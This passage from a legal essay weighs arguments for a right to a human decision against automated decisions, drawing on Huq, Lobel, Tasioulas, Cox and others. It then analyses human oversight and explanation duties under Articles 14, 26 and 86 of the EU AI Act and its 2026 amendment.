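Huq argues that a right to a human decision has content only if it requires human judgment at a particular moment, after the model has classified a particular person. A right to some human involvement would be empty, because people already choose every model's structure, select and label its training data, and maintain it once it is running. He also does not accept that an appeal to "dignity" settles the matter by itself. This is reasonable, since a 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five different senses.

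### Accuracy and the cost of a second look

Huq disputes the simplest justification for a right to a human decision, that humans make fewer mistakes. He argues that American law has never guaranteed anyone a correct decision, only a process with an acceptable rate of error. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some convictions will be wrong. For tasks that humans and models can both do, he thinks models often make fewer errors. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments, which estimated that relying on a model could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20 to 10 percent. He considers it a serious equality problem if a model's errors fall mainly on one racial group, but he doesn't think a more error-prone human would solve it.

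Taylor's case suggests a better argument. A model that is accurate overall may still lack a fact that only the affected person can supply, and a human reviewer could listen to her. Huq answers that reviewers add errors as well as remove them. If only people whom the model has refused can appeal, some, like Catherine Taylor, will have been wrongly denied a benefit. Others, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will have no good claim but appeal anyway. He expects wealth and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim, and each undeserved success may take a benefit from someone who needs it.

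As with the review of loan decisions, appeals improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they add. Here, though, the reviewer can make more mistakes and still improve accuracy if wrong refusals are common among the people who appeal. Suppose the model wrongly refused 40 of 200 people who appeal, and the reviewer reverses 80 percent of those refusals. The appeals then reduce errors as long as the reviewer reverses fewer than 20 percent of the 160 correct refusals. Even that limit may be too strict, because refusing housing to someone who qualifies may be much worse than granting it to someone who narrowly doesn't.

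Huq's most prominent evidence comes from sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines work like a simple algorithm, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This shows that discretion made sentences less uniform, but not that it made them less accurate, because there is no list of correct sentences to compare them with. Huq concedes in a footnote that disparity alone does not prove a flaw. His examples of probation officers who made risk predictions worse by overriding them are more relevant to accuracy, and later experiments on human reviewers have tested more directly whether overrides reduce it.

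Huq has two further objections to individual review. First, the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so raising a new one on appeal makes no difference. If eligibility depends only on income, the reason for a low income is irrelevant whoever decides. Second, where a missing fact does matter, Huq would rather add it to the model, which helps everyone in the same position, than correct one case at a time. For the loan applicant who cared for a sick parent, this would mean recording why people's incomes drop. This is good advice, but it doesn't help applicants whose circumstances nobody anticipated, and they are the ones who most need to speak to someone. Appeals can also show what a model lacks, as Huq acknowledges when he calls them a possible diagnostic tool.

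### Being heard by a person

A hearing might be worth having even if it never changed a result. Huq finds less support for this idea in American law than one might expect. Defendants may represent themselves even when it does them no good, which looks like a right to take part for its own sake. But most defendants speak through a lawyer, so he thinks the law protects their choice of representative rather than their personal involvement. He also doesn't think that a hope for mercy can support a right, since nobody has a claim to mercy.

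In another footnote, Huq admits that he may have no complete answer to the view that a state has a moral claim to its citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part in legal decisions about them. He says he does not find this view compelling. This gap is significant because the view is close to the dignitary rationale and because the strongest replies to him start from something similar.

His most original argument is that human decision-makers can themselves harm dignity. A welfare applicant may have to face a powerful stranger who sums up her failings in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her, whereas a machine does not look down on anyone. Some applicants would surely prefer the machine for this reason. But that supports letting people choose, as the consent exception in Article 22 does, rather than denying a human decision to those who still want one.

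Huq also suspects that people will come to care less about having a human decide. He says that what seems dehumanizing now may seem mundane to our children, and he compares the demand for human review to an aesthetic preference. Tal Zarsky, who called the strong dignitary argument neo-Luddite, similarly describes the dignitary view as anachronistic. This objection has force against arguments based on how automation makes people feel. It has much less force against a claim about how institutions ought to treat people, because people can get used to treatment that wrongs them. To refute that claim, Zarsky would have to show that it was always mistaken, not just that it had become less popular.

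### Reasons and statistics

Another possible objection to machines is that officials who coerce people should give reasons. Huq points out that they often don't. Police officers stop people in the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, and legislatures pass statutes, all without adequate explanation. He adds that a model does embody reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal and data. But their reasons for adopting a scoring method don't by themselves justify refusing Catherine Taylor. The state's frequent failure to give reasons also doesn't show that it may withhold them when it denies someone housing or keeps them in jail.

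The complaint that statistics fail to treat people as individuals applies to human decision-makers too, and Huq adds that a model can take in detailed information about one person. But he distinguishes predicting what someone will do from deciding what they have done, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been another colour. The owner, who is out and relies on the odds, would have the same evidence whatever the colour. If courts punished people on the owner's kind of evidence, punishment would not deter anyone, because the evidence against them would not depend on what they did.

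Huq accepts that this might count against using statistics to assign blame, though not against using them to predict, as in bail decisions. Even for blame, he says, the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not the individual. But if a court punishes a woman on evidence that would have been the same had she been innocent, she seems to have a complaint of her own, regardless of the effect on deterrence. Her complaint is about the evidence, though, so a human judge who relied on the same statistics would wrong her just as much.

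The last group of justifications concerns society as a whole. Requiring a human decision can slow the state down, which may be welcome when the decision is whether a drone should fire. It may also guard against excessive faith in machines, limit the power of those who own them, or leave room for the law to develop. Huq sympathizes with several of these aims but sees no reason to pursue them through individuals who may or may not appeal, when audits and other institutional checks could achieve them more reliably. He is right, because the aims are public goods, and a right that each person can decline to use is a poor way to secure them.

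### A right to a better machine

The limits Huq accepts on automation are practical. A model needs enough historical data and something measurable to predict. In 2020 he also saw no prospect of machines making decisions with an ethical component, which would rule out automating much of what courts do. This last limit no longer looks secure because, as Courtney Cox points out in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), machines have learned to imitate moral reasoning.

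Within these limits, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. He calls a model well-calibrated if it does not rely on flawed training data, meets the industry's common standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, under which a model is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people to whom it gives a 30 percent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq leaves most of the details to later work.

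For Huq, the most important question in Taylor's case is whether a flawed system classified her, rather than whether it made an error about her. If the system was sound and she was one of its rare mistakes, the mistake alone does not show that anyone wronged her. Individuals would hold the right Huq proposes, but it sets a standard for the whole system and therefore belongs almost entirely to the safety rationale. One successful claim could improve the model for thousands of people, but the right would not help someone whom a good model misjudges.

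Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, endorses Huq's analysis in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and states the conclusion more generally, as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He also gives examples of people who seem satisfied without a human decision-maker. Customers who use eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers are apparently more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. People who wait years for a government decision might likewise prefer a prompt one from a machine. But satisfaction with an automated purchase dispute is weak evidence that people would accept an automated criminal sentence. Coglianese also suggests that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions.

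### A duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, Orly Lobel (2024) argues that where AI outperforms people, the law should let individuals insist on it, should sometimes require organizations to use it, and should in some circumstances forbid humans to intervene. Lawmakers are most eager to require a human when the stakes are high. Lobel thinks this is backwards, because that is also when human error does the most harm. She wants lawmakers to compare machines with the humans they would replace on six criteria: performance, access, opacity, how easily people can trace failures, capacity to improve, and liability.

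If only results matter, even a ban on human intervention makes sense where overrides make results worse on balance, because those overrides harm people. Lobel supports the California governor's 2023 veto of a bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks, and argues that a human override could make the roads less safe. The bill's supporters also wanted to protect truckers' jobs. Lobel takes that aim seriously but insists on separating it from safety. This is also the difference between the corrective role and the warm-body role.

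Her best example comes from aviation. International rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet between them vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. The pilots can still take over if the autopilot fails. The rule takes routine control away from humans but leaves them their resilience role, so it does not show that a system is safer when nobody can stop it.

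Lobel also gives the example of clearing criminal records. The legal scholar Colleen Chien has argued that states should clear eligible records by algorithm instead of leaving the work to the people who have them. The proposal is attractive, and few people would object on dignity grounds to a machine that gives them what they want. The dignity and safety rationales conflict mainly when a machine refuses, accuses or punishes. In those cases the dispute is over whether being heard is a benefit in itself, and none of the six counts in Lobel's comparison treats it as one. She cites experimental research in which patients were willing to forgo better care to have a human decide. She takes this as a sign of irrationality, but it could equally be a sign that patients value something besides the result.

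### Judges who could be defendants

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds that do not depend on results. They accept that humans can still catch some errors that machines miss, but they expect this argument to weaken as machines improve, so they appeal to democratic equality instead. In a democracy, they argue, whoever judges should be someone whom others could judge in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant. Citizens therefore impose the verdict on one another as equals, rather than having it imposed by an outside power. A machine cannot take part in this arrangement because it will never stand trial under the same law.

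The argument suits juries very well, but it weakens as decisions become less like a jury's. A prosperous official who decides claims for housing assistance will probably never need to make one, and a loan officer acts for a company, not for the applicant's fellow citizens. The official does live under the same laws as the claimant, but so do the legislators who authorize an algorithm, and it is unclear why a human must also apply the rules that humans made. The best answer is that applying a rule to a particular person often takes further judgment, which the legislators did not exercise. A jury needs such judgment to decide whether someone acted reasonably, but applying an income threshold takes hardly any.

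### Someone who can answer for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, John Tasioulas considers the narrower proposal that AI should replace human judges. Its supporters mostly evaluate courts by their output. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Supporters can also point out that human judges are inconsistent. In a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent.

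Tasioulas deliberately chooses the rule of law, the value on which machines seem most likely to do well. He understands it as requiring clear, public and stable rules that officials follow. He argues that its main purpose is to respect people's capacity to guide their lives by reasons, so it matters how officials reach their decisions as well as whether the decisions match the rules.

An AI judge might be unable to explain its decision in a way that respects this capacity. There may be no explanation, only specialists may understand it, or it may be the wrong kind of explanation. For example, a model that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies relied on snow in the pictures. It may have been right nearly every time, but snow is not a reason for calling an animal a wolf. An AI system could also write a good legal justification after reaching its decision, but Tasioulas regards such a justification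 as fool's gold if it played no part in producing the decision.

Even a machine that explained its decision perfectly could not answer for it. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to a view of what it requires, and then takes responsibility for the result. A losing party can value this even if they think she got the law wrong. The people who design and install an AI judge are also responsible for it, but Tasioulas distinguishes their general responsibility for a system from a judge's direct responsibility to the person in front of her. A November 2025 essay on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW similarly holds that reasons must come from someone who can answer for them. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who favours algorithmic sentencing, reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more errors. Tasioulas thinks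 they have noticed something of real value.

Tasioulas also values the exchange in a trial. The parties argue from the law, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered their arguments. They treat one another as capable of reasoning, and he thinks this is worth something even if the court reaches the wrong result.

Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares real machines with ideal judges. Many judges give reasons that had little to do with their decision, and an overworked benefits officer may not listen. He replies that a human process can at least meet this ideal, so people can reasonably hope for it. This reply is more convincing for a court, whose rules secure argument and appeal, than for an office that decides a claim every few minutes. He also concedes that more consistent and efficient decisions could sometimes outweigh the values he describes, and he expects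 this to vary with the area of law. He therefore offers a strong reason to keep human judges but does not establish an absolute right to one.

### When nobody is sure what the right decision is

Cox's work on normative uncertainty gives both camps grounds for doubt. Normative uncertainty is being unsure what one ought to do, and it can remain even when one knows all the relevant facts. For example, the designer of a self-driving car might know exactly whom the car will hit if it swerves and still not know whether it should swerve.

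Many people who want human judges want a judgment to state the reasons that actually produced it. Cox argues that honest, rational judges often cannot offer this. A judge might think one theory of legal interpretation is 60 percent likely to be right and a rival theory 40 percent likely. Ruling for the claimant would be slightly better under the first theory but a grave injustice under the second. It may be rational for her to rule for the defendant, much as people insure against fires they do not expect. Her written opinion may well defend that ruling using the second theory, which she thinks is probably wrong.

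This is a much bigger problem for the argument from explanation than for the argument from answerability. The judge has not disclosed all her reasoning, but she made the decision herself and the parties can still hold her responsible for it.

Cox objects to the other camp that nobody can build a machine to make better decisions without first settling what "better" means. Engineers usually have to give a machine its objective in advance. If they are unsure of the right objective and pick one anyway, the machine's decisions will not account for how much is at stake if they picked wrongly. The machine may also choose options that no theory could justify preferring. For example, if the chosen theory rates two options equally and a rival theory rates one much higher, a machine that follows only the chosen theory may take the other.

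This call for "better" decisions is much more persuasive when people agree on what makes a decision better. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a model that identified defective water pipes. According to Huq, the human judgments that replaced it found such pipes far less often. This was plainly a loss, because everyone agrees on what counts as finding a bad pipe. There is no such agreement on what makes a criminal sentence just, or on how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one violent crime.

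Cox thinks the real choice is whether to settle a moral doubt once for a whole series of cases or to consider it afresh in each, and she does not conclude that humans should always decide. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate, so someone must choose its rules beforehand. Part of the point of a court, however, may be to confront hard cases as they arise. Some engineers are also working on machines that treat their own objectives as uncertain, so case-by-case judgment may not remain unique to humans.

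### Humans who only appear to decide

The case for a human decision assumes that a human actually makes it. *Strange Loops* (2019), by Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, distinguishes whether a human has real authority over a decision from whether a human appears to have it. A bank might send out a refusal in the name of a loan officer who never opened the file. It might also advertise an automated service in which hidden workers do some of the deciding. Either way, they argue, people cannot make informed choices about the system, and the public finds it harder to govern.

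For the applicant, a decision that a human only appears to make can be worse than an openly automated decision. An applicant who knows that a machine refused her can ask for a person to look at her case, but she has little reason to ask if she believes a person already has.

The table below shows whether each main argument for a human decision still holds if the machine is more accurate, and whether it holds if the human only signs off on the machine's decision. An argument counts as supporting an individual right if breaking the duty would wrong the affected person even when the result was correct.

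| Argument for a human | Holds if the machine is more accurate? | Holds if the human only signs off? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make fewer errors | No | No | Better procedure |
| The person knows facts that the model lacks | Yes, if review corrects more errors than it adds | No | Better procedure, which may include appeals |
| Human judgment is respectful in itself | Yes | No | An individual right to a human decision |
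| Taking part has value in itself | Yes | No | An individual right to a hearing |
| Decisions need reasons | Yes | No | An individual right to reasons, though not always from a human |
| Blame needs individual evidence | Yes | No | An individual right to proper evidence, whoever decides |
| Humans slow the state down | Yes | Partly | Better procedure |
| Judges should be open to judgment themselves | Yes | No | An individual right, mainly in criminal trials |
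| Someone must answer for the decision | Yes, but accuracy may outweigh it | No | An individual right, mainly in court |

If an officer signs a decision without considering the case, only the argument about slowing the state down still partly holds, because signing takes time and so limits how many decisions an agency can make. The signature may also give the applicant someone to blame, but Tasioulas means more than this by answerability, since such an officer has no decision of their own to defend.

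Of the arguments for human oversight, those for an individual right to a human decision set the strictest requirements for the human's role. A legislature that accepts them has to give the human enough time to consider each case and the authority to overrule the AI, even if this doesn't improve accuracy. Doing this is expensive for an agency with a million claims a year. It is far easier to justify in criminal trials, where the arguments from role-reversibility and answerability are strongest and courts already hear defendants one at a time.

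## The EU AI Act's oversight duty for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some of these systems are products, or safety parts of products, that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The rest are used in the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include policing, border control, education, hiring and credit scoring. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but nobody has to comply with Article 14 until December 2027 at the earliest.

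Article 14 of the AI Act focuses on systems that might do harm, while Article 22 of the GDPR focuses on decisions about a person, because the AI Act is largely a product-safety law.

### Product-safety law for AI

EU law on products such as toys and lifts follows a standard pattern. The manufacturer has to make sure the product meets safety requirements, show that it does and attach a CE mark. National authorities check products on the market and can have dangerous ones withdrawn.

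The AI Act applies this pattern to software. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the Act's definitions of "conformity assessment", "CE marking" and "recall". The provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, must show that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has separate duties. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessment body, so most providers will assess their own systems.

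The Act takes this form partly because of its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić argues that, as well as making trade easier, the EU has come to use this power to build a regulated market that protects public interests, especially fundamental rights.

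The people whom product law protects usually have no part in applying it. A lift passenger benefits from the rule that lifts need an emergency brake, but the rule binds the manufacturer, and she cannot use it to demand a brake inspection before her ride. Article 14 likewise gives a person affected by a high-risk AI system no right to invoke. She can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so can any person or company with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act, whether or not the system affected them.

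Almada and Petit (2025) warn in *The EU AI Act* that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if the law ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. For example, a product can be acceptably safe even if it harms a few users, whereas a right belongs to each person individually.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text, which has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. That paragraph does not assign anyone to oversee them.

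Under the second paragraph, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, for example if a bank decides mortgages with a score that the provider designed for small loans. Oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, testing, accuracy and cybersecurity. The safety rationale is clearest here, because the overseer is a last layer of protection against risks that the engineers could not remove.

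Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, such as an alarm or a pause control, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as checking a sample of results each day. It can also do both.

The fourth paragraph describes what the overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

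- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The item on automation bias requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of the bias, but people can know about it and still have it. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen.

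The power to override applies "in any particular situation", so an overseer must be able to change the result for a single person. This is the item most useful to someone the system has misjudged. But Article 14 does not require the overseer to use this power, or to look at that person's case.

The stop function is a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because switching a machine off can be dangerous. A credit model can stop safely if applications wait for a loan officer, but software steering a vehicle has to bring it to rest somewhere safe before shutting down.

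### Two people to confirm a match

The fifth paragraph adds that a deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

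The rule's protection against false matches depends largely on the two people checking "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second checker can see that the first has already said yes, or if both simply trust the software, the figure may stay close to one in ten. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of true matches, the pair will reject almost 10 percent, since either can block a match. This trade-off makes sense if a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

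The exemption can remove much of this protection where people need it most. The requirement for a second checker does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can make someone lose their liberty or their chance of asylum.

Article 26 fills part of the gap for police searches of recorded footage. When police use such a system to search for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They also may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. This last rule closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, since it depends on the effect on the person and requires more than the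 system's output, but it has no exception for consent. Of the Act's oversight rules, it comes closest to requiring a human decision. It may still have a safety purpose, because a false match is an obvious risk.

### What the deployer must do

Article 14 would achieve little if deployers assigned no one to oversee the system. Under *Article 26*, as given on the European Commission's page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They otherwise remain free to organise their own staff and resources. The article does not specify how many cases one person may oversee or how long each should take, so a deployer could appoint a well-trained overseer and give them far too much to do. The Act does not specify whether "necessary support" includes enough time, though one could argue that it does.

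Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, rather than leave it to the overseer to decide whether to stop it.

They must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, major disruption to infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully discriminated against women could therefore cause a serious incident without physically endangering anyone.

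The Act lets banks satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial-services law. For the woman whose bank refused her a loan, the quality of monitoring may therefore depend on rules written for other risks. The bank must still tell her that it is using a high-risk system. This duty applies to Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people, so she should be told about the system even if a loan officer made the final decision.

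### A power grid and an exam

Article 14 applies the same wording to a system that runs part of an electricity grid and one that grades exams, although only the exam system assesses people. Suppose the grid system predicts when power lines will overload and can reroute electricity or disconnect a district to prevent a wider blackout, and the exam system marks school-leaving essays for an exam board.

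Annex III covers both systems that evaluate learning outcomes and grid systems, but a grid system is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes two ways to qualify as one under the European Commission's guidance. Either the system's purpose is to prevent danger, or it has another purpose but its failure would cause danger. The grid system in the example qualifies in the first way. Software that schedules power stations to save money might qualify in the second.

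| The overseer must be able to | In the grid control room | At the exam board |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and spot abnormal behaviour | Know that the system has seen few severe storms; notice a failed sensor | Know that it has seen few essays by second-language writers; notice a sudden fall in one school's marks |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Check an all-clear against other instruments | Read an essay before looking at the proposed mark |
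| Interpret the output | Know how often a warning of overload comes true | Know how reliable a mark near a grade boundary is |
| Override | Refuse to disconnect a district | Change a mark |
| Stop safely | Return to conventional control with the power still on | Hold back the results and return to human marking |

Article 14 suits the grid well. The engineer's job is to prevent a blackout, and the people who would suffer from one want the engineer to succeed. They have no claim to be heard before a switch opens, because nobody is deciding anything about them as individuals. But a person may be too slow to veto the system's response to a fault. Baum and Laux discuss a similar case, a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. A human can still set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, and a grid engineer could likewise decide in advance which districts the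 system may never disconnect.

Suppose an exam board uses an AI system to mark 10,000 essays. The system gets 200 of them badly wrong, and an examiner checks a random sample of 500. The sample will contain about ten of the bad marks, which should be enough to show that something is wrong. If the errors have a common cause, such as how the system treats second-language writers, the board can find the other essays by those writers and mark them again. This would be good oversight under Article 14, even though no examiner might ever read most of the essays.

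But if the errors are scattered, about 190 students will keep a bad mark unless someone reads all the essays. One of them may have written an original essay that the system could not assess properly. The examiner had the power to change her mark but never saw her work. Article 14 does not entitle her to have a person read the essay, to explain what she meant, or to have the mark reconsidered. Outside the Act, national education law may let her appeal, and she may have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Act leaves unaffected, if the marking was solely automated.

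A student whose mark is correct has no complaint under Article 14, even if no human read what she wrote. On the strong dignitary view, she has still been wronged, and so have the other 9,799 students with correct marks.

### Dignity as a risk to reduce

A defender of Article 14 could correctly reply that its aim includes protecting fundamental rights, one of which is dignity. Article 1 of the Act refers to the rights in the EU's Charter, which begins with human dignity. *The EU AI Act and the challenge of protecting fundamental rights* attributes a "dual rationale" to the Act, of which product safety is only one part.

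Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimise" risks to these rights, and the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This approach works well for only some rights. For example, an exam board can compare the marks of different groups of students, estimate how often the system unfairly disadvantages one group, and make that happen less often. Nobody has a right to be free of all risk of discrimination by software, so reducing the risk is a reasonable way to protect people.

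Dignity in the strong sense does not fit the definition. If a student is wronged whenever a machine judges her work, the probability of that wrong is 100 percent. Training the overseer better would not lower it, because only human marking avoids the wrong. The Act allows machines to grade exams as long as the grading meets the requirements for high-risk systems, so its drafters cannot have regarded machine judgment as a wrong in itself.

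The weak form of the dignitary argument fits Article 14 better. Failing to hear a student could count as a risk to her fundamental rights, and since oversight must suit its context, a provider could decide that an exam system needs a channel for students to question their marks. A regulator might even insist on one. This is a possible reading of Article 14, and probably the most generous one, but the student could not enforce it herself if neither the provider nor the regulator adopted it.

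The Act's drafters could protect dignity more firmly by banning a practice altogether. The 2026 amendment to the Act bans AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and its preamble lists the victims' dignity among the reasons. Companies cannot comply with that ban by appointing an overseer to keep the number of such images low. The legislature chose to control the risks of AI exam marking rather than ban it.

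### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the affected person more than any other part of the Act. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. They must believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but they need not prove the harm first.

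The Article 86 right to an explanation does not cover critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power could not use it to ask the grid operator why. This exclusion fits the dignitary rationale, since a power cut involves no judgment of a person, though an explanation might still have helped expose a fault. The student can ask for an explanation if her mark affects her significantly, as a school-leaving result often would.

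Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in one respect. The GDPR right to information about the logic of an automated decision, which the CJEU strengthened in the Dun & Bradstreet case, applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with help from a system. The explanation of the system's role may be especially useful, because it should show the student whether an examiner read her essay or merely approved the machine's mark. She needs to know this to judge whether she has a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR.

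Article 86 does not apply, however, where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, expects the article to have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

The right also does not include human review. The student can learn how the board arrived at her mark, but Article 86 does not oblige the board to listen to her answer or reconsider. Nor does it require a human to give the explanation, so the board could have software write it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation can show the student what to challenge, but her right to challenge it must come from another law.

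### Why compliance is hard to test

Whether the exam board's oversight is "effective" depends partly on human psychology, so it is harder to check than whether the system keeps logs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two main ways to check it in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

The easier way to audit human oversight is to use a checklist. An auditor might confirm that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, that the overseer has had suitable training and that a stop button exists. But all of this could be true of an overseer who approves everything. Adding more items, such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, does not solve the problem, because the list could go on indefinitely.

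The other way is to test the overseers themselves. Researchers could watch them work for a set period and record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. They could also run controlled experiments on the design, for example to learn which kind of explanation from the system helps overseers most. This measures what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but it takes time, money and people trained in empirical research. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after the software or the staff change.

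Small tests can mislead as well. Suppose an exam board secretly plants ten wrong marks and passes any examiner who finds at least eight. An examiner who catches 60 percent of errors on average would still pass about one time in six. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 80, the same examiner would almost never pass, but the board would have to prepare ten times as many essays.

Langer and colleagues see a deeper problem: some of the risks have no clear standard of correctness. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Safety-based oversight is therefore easiest to verify where no one is being judged. A power line either overloads or it doesn't, so a control room can test its engineers on simulated faults with known answers. Experienced examiners may disagree about what an essay deserves, so one may see an override as a correction and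 another as a mistake.

Several organisations, including the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards that may settle some of this. Langer and colleagues warn that until they do, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. This seems sensible, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong, so some testing of the overseers should be routine for systems that can do serious harm.

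### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products with their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

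The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 or 86. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) similarly concludes that it left the Act's core obligations alone. Some of its other provisions could still affect how much oversight takes place:

- **Products.** The Commission can now limit the application of several articles, including Article 14, to products whose own safety rules give equivalent protection. Machinery has moved out of the Act's direct reach, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
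- **Training.** Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, only to support their learning. This matters less for overseers, who must still be competent and trained under Article 26.
- **Existing systems.** A system that is already on the market when the duties begin escapes them unless its design changes significantly, and the amendment makes clear that this includes new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

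The exception for existing systems could matter most in practice. A private grid operator that installs its system in November 2027 may never have to meet Article 14 if the design stays much the same. A state exam board in the same position would have until August 2030 to comply, and several more years of students would receive their results before then.

The timing of Article 86 is less clear. It is not in the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Probably nobody can rely on it before then, though a student who asked for an explanation today could argue that it already applies.

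### The six questions for Articles 14, 26 and 86

| Question | Oversight under Articles 14 and 26 | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke the duty? | The authorities, to whom anyone can complain | The affected person |
| What triggers it? | The system's classification as high-risk | A significant decision based on the system's output, which the person considers harmful |
| When does the human act? | While the system is in use, and before any action on a biometric match | After the decision, if a human is involved at all |
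| What must the human be able to do? | Understand, override and stop the system | Nothing, since software could give the explanation |
| Can the affected person waive it? | No | She can choose not to ask |
| Would it survive proof that the machine is more accurate? | Mostly | Yes |
| Rationale it supports | Safety | Weak dignitary form, with some safety value |

The answer to the sixth question is "mostly" because oversight only has to be proportionate to the risk. If the exam system proved more accurate than the examiners, the board could reasonably check fewer essays and tell its overseers to change marks only rarely. The board would still need someone to watch for new faults and stop the marking if necessary. The European Parliament wanted to tell overseers not to interfere when interfering would make results worse, but the final Article 14 contains no such limit. An examiner must therefore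 remain able to overrule a system that is usually right, and the Act lets the board decide when they should.

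## The EU directive on platform work, which contains both kinds of duty

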